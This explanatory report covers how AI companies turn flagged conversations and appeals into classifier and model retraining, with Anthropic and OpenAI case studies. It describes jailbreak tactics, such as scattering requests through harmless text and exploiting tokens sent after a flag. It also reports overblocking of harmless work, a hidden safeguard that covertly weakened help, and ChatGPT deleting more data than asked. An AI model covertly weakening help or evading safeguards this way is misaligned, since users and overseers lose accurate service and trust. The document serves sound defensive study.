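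The team compared this mixed method with random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled examples from public sources. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training data after labelling. About 40% of the samples chosen by the mixed method were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For individual categories, the mixed method found 10 to 22 times as many examples. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of its samples and 0.03% of the random ones, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 instead of perhaps one. Classifiers trained with the mixed method also improved more in every category than those trained with random selection.

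These figures come from short texts and a much simpler classifier than companies use now, and the categories didn't include phishing or cyberattacks. The reasoning still applies, but the 40% figure doesn't measure prevalence, because the method deliberately picked out violations.

Pinterest's newer system deals with that problem by recording how likely it was to choose each item. It favours content that many people have seen and that its safety models score as risky, but gives everything some chance of selection. When it calculates prevalence, it corrects for this preference, so an item ten times as likely to be chosen as another counts for a tenth as much. The risk score affects which items get labelled, but not which label they get. Over a year of daily use, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

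In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference for content with high risk scores made the prevalence estimate much more precise, but an extreme preference made it almost three times less precise than the moderate one did. An AI company could adapt the method by leaving out the number of views, since usually only one person sees a chatbot conversation. It could then find training examples and still estimate how common they are.

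For its more recent GPT-5.4 cybersecurity tests, OpenAI used conversations that classifiers had flagged. It also grouped conversations by similarity, which can help testers cover different types of request, and added artificial examples of situations that rarely occur in real traffic. The company warns that these tests are deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use.

Even if every label were correct, a classifier trained only on violations could learn to flag harmless text that shares their wording. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could treat the phrase "all immigrants" alone as hateful, and 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were undesired. A phishing classifier could learn the same kind of shortcut if every message about a locked bank account in its training data were fraudulent. Flagged conversations that reviewers judge harmless are therefore worth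 keeping, because they are examples of permitted use that resembles a violation.

For very rare categories, the OpenAI team also generated artificial examples with a language model, which helped when people checked them. But performance got worse when the team added a large set labelled automatically, based only on what the prompt had asked the model to write. The experiment used artificial text rather than enforcement flags, but it suggests that the errors in unchecked labels may not cancel out, even in a large dataset.

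### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewers often disagree because the instructions are unclear. OpenAI held regular meetings to discuss ambiguous cases and cases where its outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Dividing broad categories into levels of severity also helped, because annotators no longer had to give a threat of murder and an insulting stereotype the same label.

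The simplest measure of label quality, how often two people agree, is misleading when violations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rules, an annotator who marks everything as permitted will agree with a perfect auditor 99.9% of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked ten examples that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored as likely violations. This could reveal both permitted content wrongly labelled as undesired and violations that annotators had missed. With only 20 examples, one mistake changes the score considerably, so the check is better at identifying a category with serious labelling problems than at measuring its exact error rate.

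The team also used classifiers to find suspicious labels. They split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. If the score contradicted an existing label, they marked the example for checking. Auditors read a random portion of these examples, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all of them. This can catch careless mistakes but not errors that all the annotators share. For example, if everyone labels authorised phishing drills as attacks, both classifiers will learn to do the same.

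A majority vote has this weakness too, and can hide useful information. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a paper on small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, uses several public datasets in which people labelled harmful content. For two of them, it counts an example as a violation if most annotators chose that category, and as a non-violation only if none did. This produces cleaner labels by leaving out some of the examples on which annotators disagreed. But a company that discarded every disputed phishing conversation would have little data for teaching its classifier where the boundary lies between attacks and drills.

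It is therefore better to store the individual votes and have an expert look at why people disagreed. If the policy is unclear, collecting more votes won't fix it. Pinterest's experts carry out a similar review of prominent items that its system repeatedly identifies as violations, deciding whether each one reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a simple labelling mistake.

### Labels after a policy change

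A policy change can make old labels wrong, because a label is correct only under the rule that the reviewer applied.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* creates training data by pairing the same content with different policy clauses, so that it violates one clause but not another. In one example, a chatbot reply recommends an app for tracking social media, and only the clause and the label differ between the two versions. A classifier trained on such pairs has to use the policy, because recognising a suspicious topic isn't enough to get both labels right.

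The paper also marks content as not violating a category only if the original dataset's list included that category, because annotators who had no privacy category, for example, never decided whether the content violated anyone's privacy. Enforcement files can have the same gap. A reviewer who dismisses a phishing flag may not have checked for malware, so the label should be "not phishing" rather than "permitted".

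A company can keep track of policy changes by storing the policy version with every label. Pinterest does this, and also records which model and instructions produced the label. It periodically relabels older content under the current rules so that its measurements remain comparable. An AI company can't relabel a conversation it has deleted, and may have to stop using the old label for any rule that has changed.

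### Successful appeals as corrections

A successful appeal can correct a mistake that both the classifier and the reviewer made. If the user in the phishing case had been running an authorised drill and the company reversed the ban, the conversation might become a valuable example of permitted use. There may be few such cases, since Anthropic (2025) reported about 1,000 reversals from 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025.

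But the reason for the reversal matters. To prove that the drill was authorised, the user may have sent a contract that the classifier would never see. If engineers changed the label to "permitted", they could teach the classifier to allow identical emails from real criminals. In that case, it would be better to give the user special permission and keep the contract out of the classifier's training. OpenAI has a programme of this kind for cybersecurity, which gives approved users more access because OpenAI's monitoring is likely to flag some legitimate work.

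Other reversals don't correct any judgment about content. A user may win an appeal because the company got their location wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between users and social media platforms, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its rulings. But TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that some users won only because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, so those rulings can't be used to judge whether the original label was right.

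A label can be wrong even if no appeal has succeeded, because some users never appeal and others can't get a decision reversed. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company currently can't unblock an individual end user's identifier once it has blocked it. If the block was a mistake, engineers won't learn of it from a reversal.

When an appeal reveals a wrong label, engineers need to find the message responsible and correct its label in every training and test set that contains it. They should also look for similar conversations, because the same misunderstanding may have affected many of them. OpenAI's method for suspicious labels could work here. Auditors would check a random portion of the similar conversations and have the whole group relabelled if more than 30% were wrong.

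## Retraining the classifiers that watch the model

A corrected label affects a classifier only after engineers retrain it, and the corrected cases alone are rarely enough to train on. A month of review might turn up 20 phishing attempts the classifier missed and 300 harmless conversations it flagged. Engineers have to work out what went wrong in those cases, produce many more examples like them, and check that the retrained classifier hasn't become worse at something else.

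### The procedure

The steps below combine the labelling practices already described with methods from Anthropic's papers and announcements. Suppose the phishing classifier misses fake delivery notices that ask for a small fee to release a parcel, and keeps flagging banks' genuine notices about locked accounts.

1. Collect confirmed mistakes. Misses may come from investigators, outside reports or the audit sample, and false positives from reviewers' dismissals and successful appeals. Set some of each aside for testing.
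2. Find out what failed. The written rule may mention only banks, or the rule may be fine while the training data contains no delivery notices.
3. Revise the classifier constitution, the written list of allowed and disallowed content. Here engineers would add messages that imitate a courier to the disallowed content, and genuine account notices to the allowed content.
4. Generate new training examples from the revised list, select real ones, or do both.
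5. Retrain on the old and new examples together, so that the classifier doesn't get worse at catching fake bank emails.
6. Test the new version on the mistakes set aside, on older attacks and on ordinary traffic.
7. Set the threshold, the score above which the system acts.
8. Release the new version, if possible after a trial in which it scores real traffic without blocking anything.
9. Watch for new mistakes and start again.

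The second step can prevent a lot of wasted work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which outsiders tried to get past Anthropic's classifiers. One entry seemed to have beaten them completely. Retraining wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the reply.

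Test cases also need to be set aside carefully, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. If engineers train on half of a fraudster's conversations and test on the other half, the results will overstate the classifier's accuracy. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this in one experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by testing only on attacks from people whose conversations were not in the training data. An enforcement team can do the same by splitting its cases by account.

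### Writing the rules and generating examples

Sharma and colleagues wrote two lists for a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons. The disallowed list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as getting around suppliers' checks. The allowed list is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works, and everyday tasks, such as writing a film review. It also includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as "Creating a phishing scam", because without them the classifier might learn to react to anything sinister instead of only to chemical weapons.

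A helpful-only model, trained to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones, then writes requests and replies for the items on both lists. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by adding known tricks for evading safeguards. Each example gets its label from the list it came from, so reviewers don't have to judge every one.

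The allowed list helps the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid blocking ordinary users. Adding the examples generated from it improved performance against attacks by more than 40%. The likely reason is that engineers choose the threshold to limit false positives. If a classifier confuses soap-making with weapons-making, they have to raise the threshold until most requests about soap get through, which also lets through more requests about weapons.

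Experience from deployment can also inform the list. In preliminary experiments, the team identified harmless subjects that the classifier blocked too often, added them to the allowed list and retrained the classifier, and false positives fell. Anthropic used the same approach on a much larger scale for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Generated labels can still be wrong. The team tried adding model-generated attacks to the training data, along with supposedly harmless requests generated the same way. It left this material out for the chemical-weapons classifier because the "harmless" requests were too close to the forbidden ones. This fits the earlier OpenAI experiment in which a large set of unchecked artificial examples made a moderation classifier worse.

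### Real conversations and synthetic examples

Real flagged conversations make more realistic training data than synthetic ones. In a sample of traffic from Anthropic's chat app, the average input was about 19,000 tokens long. A model asked to invent phishing requests may produce only a few tidy sentences, and a classifier trained on those would be poorly prepared to find one such request in a long conversation full of pasted documents. Cunningham and colleagues, who trained their classifiers on synthetic data, suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve them.

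Synthetic data raises fewer privacy problems than user data. A company that generates its examples doesn't need to settle whether its terms allow training on each flagged conversation, or to find and remove private details. It still needs to be careful if it gives the generator a real conversation to imitate, because names and business details can survive the rewriting. Sharma and colleagues took their general pool of harmless examples from outside contractors instead of users.

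For rare harms, synthetic data is often the only practical way to get enough examples. A company may see very few real attempts to make a chemical weapon, but it can generate thousands of artificial ones. But a generator covers only the harms somebody thought to list. Anthropic's account summaries, described earlier, flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although the instructions hadn't mentioned such purchases. Real traffic can reveal such gaps, which a generator can then fill.

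Synthetic data is also faster to get. Engineers can edit a rule and start generating examples immediately, while real examples accumulate only as people attempt the harm and reviewers confirm it. Sharma and colleagues could therefore fix weaknesses during development without collecting data by hand.

For most categories, it seems best to train the classifier mostly on synthetic examples and use confirmed real cases to find its gaps and test the retrained version. Real cases should make up a larger share of the training data when the harm is common and hard to identify without context, as with phishing. A generator can easily write a fake bank email, but it is worse at covering all the legitimate reasons people ask about one.

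### Setting the threshold

Engineers can change how much a classifier blocks by moving its threshold, without retraining it. In this invented example, users again hold 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are real phishing attempts.

| Classifier | Threshold | Phishing caught, out of 100 | Permitted conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.7 | 60 | 70 |
| Old | 0.5 | 80 | 320 |
| Old | 0.3 | 92 | 1,400 |
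| Retrained | 0.5 | 92 | 320 |

Catching 12 more attempts with the old classifier means flagging 1,080 more harmless conversations. The retrained classifier catches the same 92 attempts with less than a quarter of the false positives. A company that announces a large drop in false positives may have retrained its classifier or set the old one to flag fewer conversations, and readers can tell which only if they know how many violations were caught.

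Retraining also changes what the scores mean. A threshold of 0.5 may be stricter or looser with the new classifier than with the old one, so engineers have to choose the threshold again each time.

Sharma and colleagues first set three limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, and kept the combination that caught the most attacks within those limits. The classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to reveal models that refuse too much. On single-turn WildChat requests, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.

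A company can also decide how much harmful use it must catch, then accept the false positives that result. This makes more sense for biological weapons than for spam. It's also easier to accept if flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, because a user whose request was harmless still gets an answer.

### Refusals and cost in Anthropic's two systems

The 2025 paper reports on several classifiers, and its best-known results come from more than one of them. In the competition, outsiders tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat app, which made it unusable as a product.

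A later version, trained on the chemical-weapons lists, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the outsiders in the competition never attacked this version.

The low average also hides large differences between users. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam set and 26% of those in a much harder, graduate-level one. A company that tests only on ordinary traffic could easily miss the higher error rate, because few users ask graduate-level chemistry questions.

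Further attacks on the 2025 design led to the 2026 system. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others got the model to give replies that made sense only alongside the request. A classifier that reads only the reply can miss the second kind of attack, so Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

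They offset the added compute by checking in two stages, much as OpenAI does for biology. The lightweight first classifier only passes suspicious conversations on and doesn't block them, so many false positives are acceptable. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined both scores to make the decision.

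| System | Cost compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most impressive result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs. Its refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the classifiers scored conversations without interfering.

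The paper contrasts this 0.05% with the 0.38% of the year before, but the rebuilt earlier design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the choice of thresholds or better training rather than the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs in the middle of the table, which are easier to explain. Some of the refusals may have been of real attacks, so none of these figures is exactly a false positive rate.

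The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found only between one and two if it had been exactly as weak as the two-stage system without a probe. The comparison with the earlier design is more persuasive, since its rate would have produced nearly four. Expert testers outside the competition found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

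### How far a few observed attacks generalise

Investigators often find one clear example of a new attack long before they have enough cases to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a classifier can learn from one example. They used six known types of attack on a model's safeguards, including disguising a request and building up to it over several messages. For each type, they showed a language model one successful attack and had it make 1,000 attempts at writing variants aimed at other harmful requests.

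The team then retrained a classifier that screened requests to GPT-4o and two smaller open models. They adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level, so the classifier couldn't improve just by blocking more requests. New attacks of the six kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. When the researchers altered the attacks in ways the classifier hadn't been trained on, the success rate fell to less than 1/15 of its earlier level.

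Much of this improvement came from the generated variants. About 1.3% of attacks across both tests still succeeded when the training data included the variants, compared with about 12% when it contained only the original examples, repeated to make up the same amount of data. The team also had a model write text patterns to filter out attacks. These patterns worked well on familiar versions of the attacks but much less well on altered ones, which suggests that the retrained classifier had learned more than the wording.

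The results are old, and the models were much weaker than today's. The altered attacks were also variations on the same six methods, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier can anticipate a new method. For enforcement teams, Peng and colleagues' most important assumption is that somebody notices the first successful attack. They acknowledge that a fast response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm. The method is therefore a poor main defence against biological weapons, but it suits phishing, where each attempt does limited damage and fraudsters reuse what works.

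### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic has described several rounds of classifier changes for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system told the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

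This figure includes sessions in which the classifiers correctly intervened, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the earlier trial, because that trial counted single requests, while a session can contain many, and because Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology as well as weapons.

The high rate was partly deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that makes a request look slightly safer may get an attacker only into the margin, where the model's help is of little use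 for an attack.

The margin makes blocked requests harder to label. Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to help fix a bug and a classifier blocks the request. The programmer has done nothing wrong, but the classifier may have worked as engineers intended. Anthropic's explanation of the margin counts such a block as a false positive. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude it. A company that records only "false positive" can't tell later whether to retrain the classifier or narrow the margin, so it needs separate labels for classifier errors and blocks caused by the margin.

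Security researchers immediately complained that the classifiers blocked harmless requests. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, also thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Engineers can use complaints like these to decide which subjects to look at first, but not to establish how often the classifiers were wrong.

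Anthropic had also included a narrower safeguard that users couldn't see. It made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with some advanced AI development, and the company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can be narrower and make very few mistakes. Users have a strong claim to know when a company is limiting the help they get, even if the safeguards then have to be broader.

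### The updates to Fable 5

The first retraining followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour and restored access on July 1.

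Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the specific technique in the report in over 99% of cases. It gave no result for altered versions, where the classifier in the 2024 experiment did noticeably worse. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

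This trade may not have been worth making on safety grounds alone. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It believed the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The new classifier therefore made ordinary programming more difficult in order to block something the company considered unlikely to be dangerous, though the government's action gave the company a strong reason to make the trade anyway.

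The August 7 update went in the other direction. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and many people with questions about symptoms or lab results got the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then developed new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

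In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons, but didn't say how often it failed to. The 85% drop is good evidence that ordinary users met fewer blocks, but it doesn't show that the classifier still catches harmful requests, since switching it off would also reduce fallbacks.

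Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and that users of the company's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These figures measure different things because Anthropic had also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 could not do. Suppose 40 of every 100 interventions had been for this kind of work. Allowing it would remove those 40 without making the classifier any more accurate, and better training would need to remove only 20 more to reach 60%.

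The same announcement describes the 85% as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in August the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* repeated both percentages and connected them to complaints from customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

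Outsiders would find these figures hard to check. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that when Fable 5 is tested with its classifiers on, the system being tested can change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. A result is useful for later comparison only if the company records which classifier version and threshold produced it.

None of these accounts reports how often the classifiers miss harm in real traffic. The system card comes closest, with a test of how many harmful cybersecurity examples the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they catch essentially all of the examples. That is reassuring about the kinds of attack Anthropic already knows, but it can be misleading about attacks nobody has found. Anthropic evidently didn't consider the result conclusive, since it kept a wide safety margin while it worked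 on making the classifiers more robust.

### Where the training data came from

Experience in deployment prompted these changes. An outside report led to the June classifier, and Anthropic knew that its biology and cybersecurity classifiers were blocking too many harmless requests. But the company doesn't say in these accounts that it trained the new classifiers on users' flagged conversations.

For the biology classifier, Anthropic says only that it developed the training data "based on that constitution". This sounds like the synthetic method of 2025, although Anthropic may also have used some real examples. For the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic "sourced a dataset of violative cyber exchanges", altered the examples to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks that the model does by itself, because these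 make large-scale abuse possible. The original exchanges could have come from users, paid testers, contractors or another model.

The same doubt applies to the business data that Anthropic began storing in June. The company said it wouldn't train new Claude models on the data but would use it to find new attacks and reduce false positives. That could mean training a classifier on customers' text, or only reading a wrongly blocked request and adding a line to the constitution.

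Anthropic is more explicit about using real traffic for testing. For Fable 5.1, it sampled conversations its monitoring probes had picked out about finding vulnerabilities. A language model graded them, and Anthropic combined the results using a method meant to protect users' privacy. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5's had.

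## Changing how the model itself responds

A better classifier catches more phishing requests, but the main model will still write the email whenever the classifier misses one. To prevent that, engineers have to change how the main model responds.

Before training on a flagged conversation, engineers should check whether the current model still has the problem. The conversation may come from an older model, and the current one may already refuse the request. Engineers can cut the conversation off after the user's message, have the current model write a new reply, and grade it. If the new reply is good, the prompt is more useful as a test than as training data.

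### What the training record looks like

Suppose the current model still writes the fake bank email. After removing the bank's name and other private details, engineers could use the prompt in any of these ways:

| Use | What engineers store with the prompt | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reply | A reply that declines and offers to draft a genuine notice with no link | The model learns to imitate the reply |
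| Reward model | The phishing email and the ideal reply, with the ideal reply marked as better | The reward model learns to score such emails lower, and the main model learns from its scores |
| Written policy | The category "fraud" and the policy's rules on fraud, but no reply | The model writes its own replies, and reward models score them against the rules |
| Test | An instruction to fail any reply containing a usable phishing email | The weights don't change |

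People can write the ideal replies, but OpenAI has automated much of this work. In the method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, engineers add the relevant policy to the prompt, and a reasoning model uses it to reason before answering. Another model discards unsafe answers. Engineers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the main model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them. If the policy changes, they can generate new replies from any of the prompts they have kept.

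Changing a reward model has wider effects because it scores replies to many prompts that nobody has labelled. A few wrong judgments about phishing could also lower the scores of honest security notices. Anthropic has said that flagged outputs can lead to such changes, without naming a model, type of harm or flagged case. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is even less specific, stating that the company monitors Claude's behaviour after release and uses "that feedback to improve safety over time".

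Training against a written policy fits enforcement files best, because it requires only a prompt and a category from each record, not a reply or the verdict on the user. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written document called Claude's constitution, which sets out general principles for Claude's behaviour and is separate from the classifier constitutions described earlier.

### Changes to the system prompt

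Changing the system prompt is quicker than training and easier to reverse. For the phishing case, engineers might add a sentence telling the model not to write messages that pose as a bank and ask for passwords.

In June 2026, Anthropic updated the system prompt of its chat app, claude.ai, after finding that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had also found room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The updates largely dealt with these problems.

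This remedy applies only where the company controls the prompt. A business that uses the same model through the API writes its own system prompt, or has none. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with the app's safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic reported a similar benefit from the app's instructions for Mythos 5.1. An improvement that users notice in the app is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has retrained the model.

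OpenAI's safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, probably also work without changing the weights. OpenAI uses them for self-harm and harm to others, and may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### How safe completions work

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates that refusal training is brittle with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One is phrased like an engineering problem, and the other begins "Tell me how to". OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second.

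The paper's alternative gives the model three options. It can answer fully if the request is harmless, give general information if some of the detail would be dangerous, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The final reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

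Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal, as well as doing what the user asked. With invented scores, the phishing prompt might produce these rewards:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished phishing email | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Same email with the link left blank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines and offers to draft a genuine notice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

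The best reply here is both safe and useful. But the email with a blank link scores higher than the plain refusal, even though a criminal could add the link in seconds. Multiplying the scores rules out only replies with a safety score of zero, so the safety model has to detect when a small omission makes no real difference.

OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, but otherwise in the same way. It then gave both models about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects, more than half of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and another model graded the answers.

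The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose was unclear, and about as safe on the others. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the paper suggests that the extra failures were probably less severe. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

The scale probably explains part of that last result. A plain refusal scored 1, while a refusal with safety advice could score 2 and one with concrete alternatives could score 3. OpenAI had trained one of the models to add such advice and alternatives.

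The human ratings are more convincing. Reviewers who weren't shown OpenAI's policy compared the two models' replies to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit activity. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and the share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

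OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which it trained with safe completions. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

The paper is direct evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions. It is also evidence that OpenAI used real conversations for testing, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained on them, because its description of the method doesn't specify where the training prompts came from.

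### Judging the reply instead of the user

A ban applies to one user, but the model has to learn a reply that suits anyone who sends the same prompt. Suppose the banned phisher had also asked how banks usually word their security notices. The question may have been part of the fraud, but a general answer is harmless and useful to other people. Training on a refuse-or-comply label taken from the ban would teach the model to refuse everyone who asks. With safe completions, a general answer can still get a high reward, whatever the company decides about the account.

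*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI had to separate the model's behavior from the user's. ChatGPT first cautioned a user against asking another person for money, then rewrote a message asking that person for a gift card. Such requests are common in romance scams. OpenAI considered the reply probably acceptable under its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but this depended on whether the user had expressed an intent to scam. If the user went on to deceive someone with the message, OpenAI would treat that as human misuse and might act against the account.

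The company found this conversation through a system that searches for conversations in which users become upset or discouraged, then has a reasoning model judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain Model Spec violations. In most of the examples, the users had done nothing wrong, so the conversations would never appear in an enforcement file. In one, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted more of a user's spreadsheet than the user wanted.

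A user's intent still matters in safe-completion training. OpenAI's policy is now based on whether a reply would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of common methods car thieves use. But if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

Safe completions probably work better for weapons than for phishing. A model can explain a dangerous chemical process in general terms and leave out the details needed to carry it out. The harm from a phishing email depends on how the user uses it, so no one can tell an authorised drill from an attack by judging the output alone.

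According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from them. This is direct evidence that OpenAI trained the model to respond to flags, but doing so doesn't require using flagged conversations as training data. The training also makes a mistaken flag more harmful, since an innocent user may get less help without ever receiving a warning or a ban.

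### The 2025 retraining for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's work on mental health conversations is the clearest public example of a company measuring failures in real traffic and then retraining its main model. The users in these conversations had generally not broken any rules, so OpenAI judged the model's replies from the start.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps. The company defined the possible harms, measured them using tests and real conversations, and checked its definitions with outside experts. It then retrained the model and changed the product, and finally measured again. It also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them to teach the model and track the results.

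More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI released the new model on October 3, 2025, and compared it with the August 15 version. The last column is calculated from the company's published test scores.

| Subject | Weekly users affected | Messages affected | Fall in poor replies in real traffic | Fall in failures on difficult tests |
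|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 95% |

OpenAI warns that the estimates of how many users and messages are affected may change materially, because small differences in measurement can change the results a lot when events are this rare. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

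The tests showed a larger improvement than real traffic did for psychosis and emotional reliance, probably in part because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was almost certain to score poorly on such cases, and a new model could score higher just by failing on different ones. The real-traffic figures are therefore better evidence of what users experienced, although the self-harm figure reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model.

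OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores in 13 categories, including hate, personal data and illicit activity. The new model scored higher in 12 of them and slightly lower on extremism (92.5%, down from 93.3%). This suggests that the retraining did little damage to safety elsewhere. But the addendum does not measure how often the model refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could have come from greater caution.

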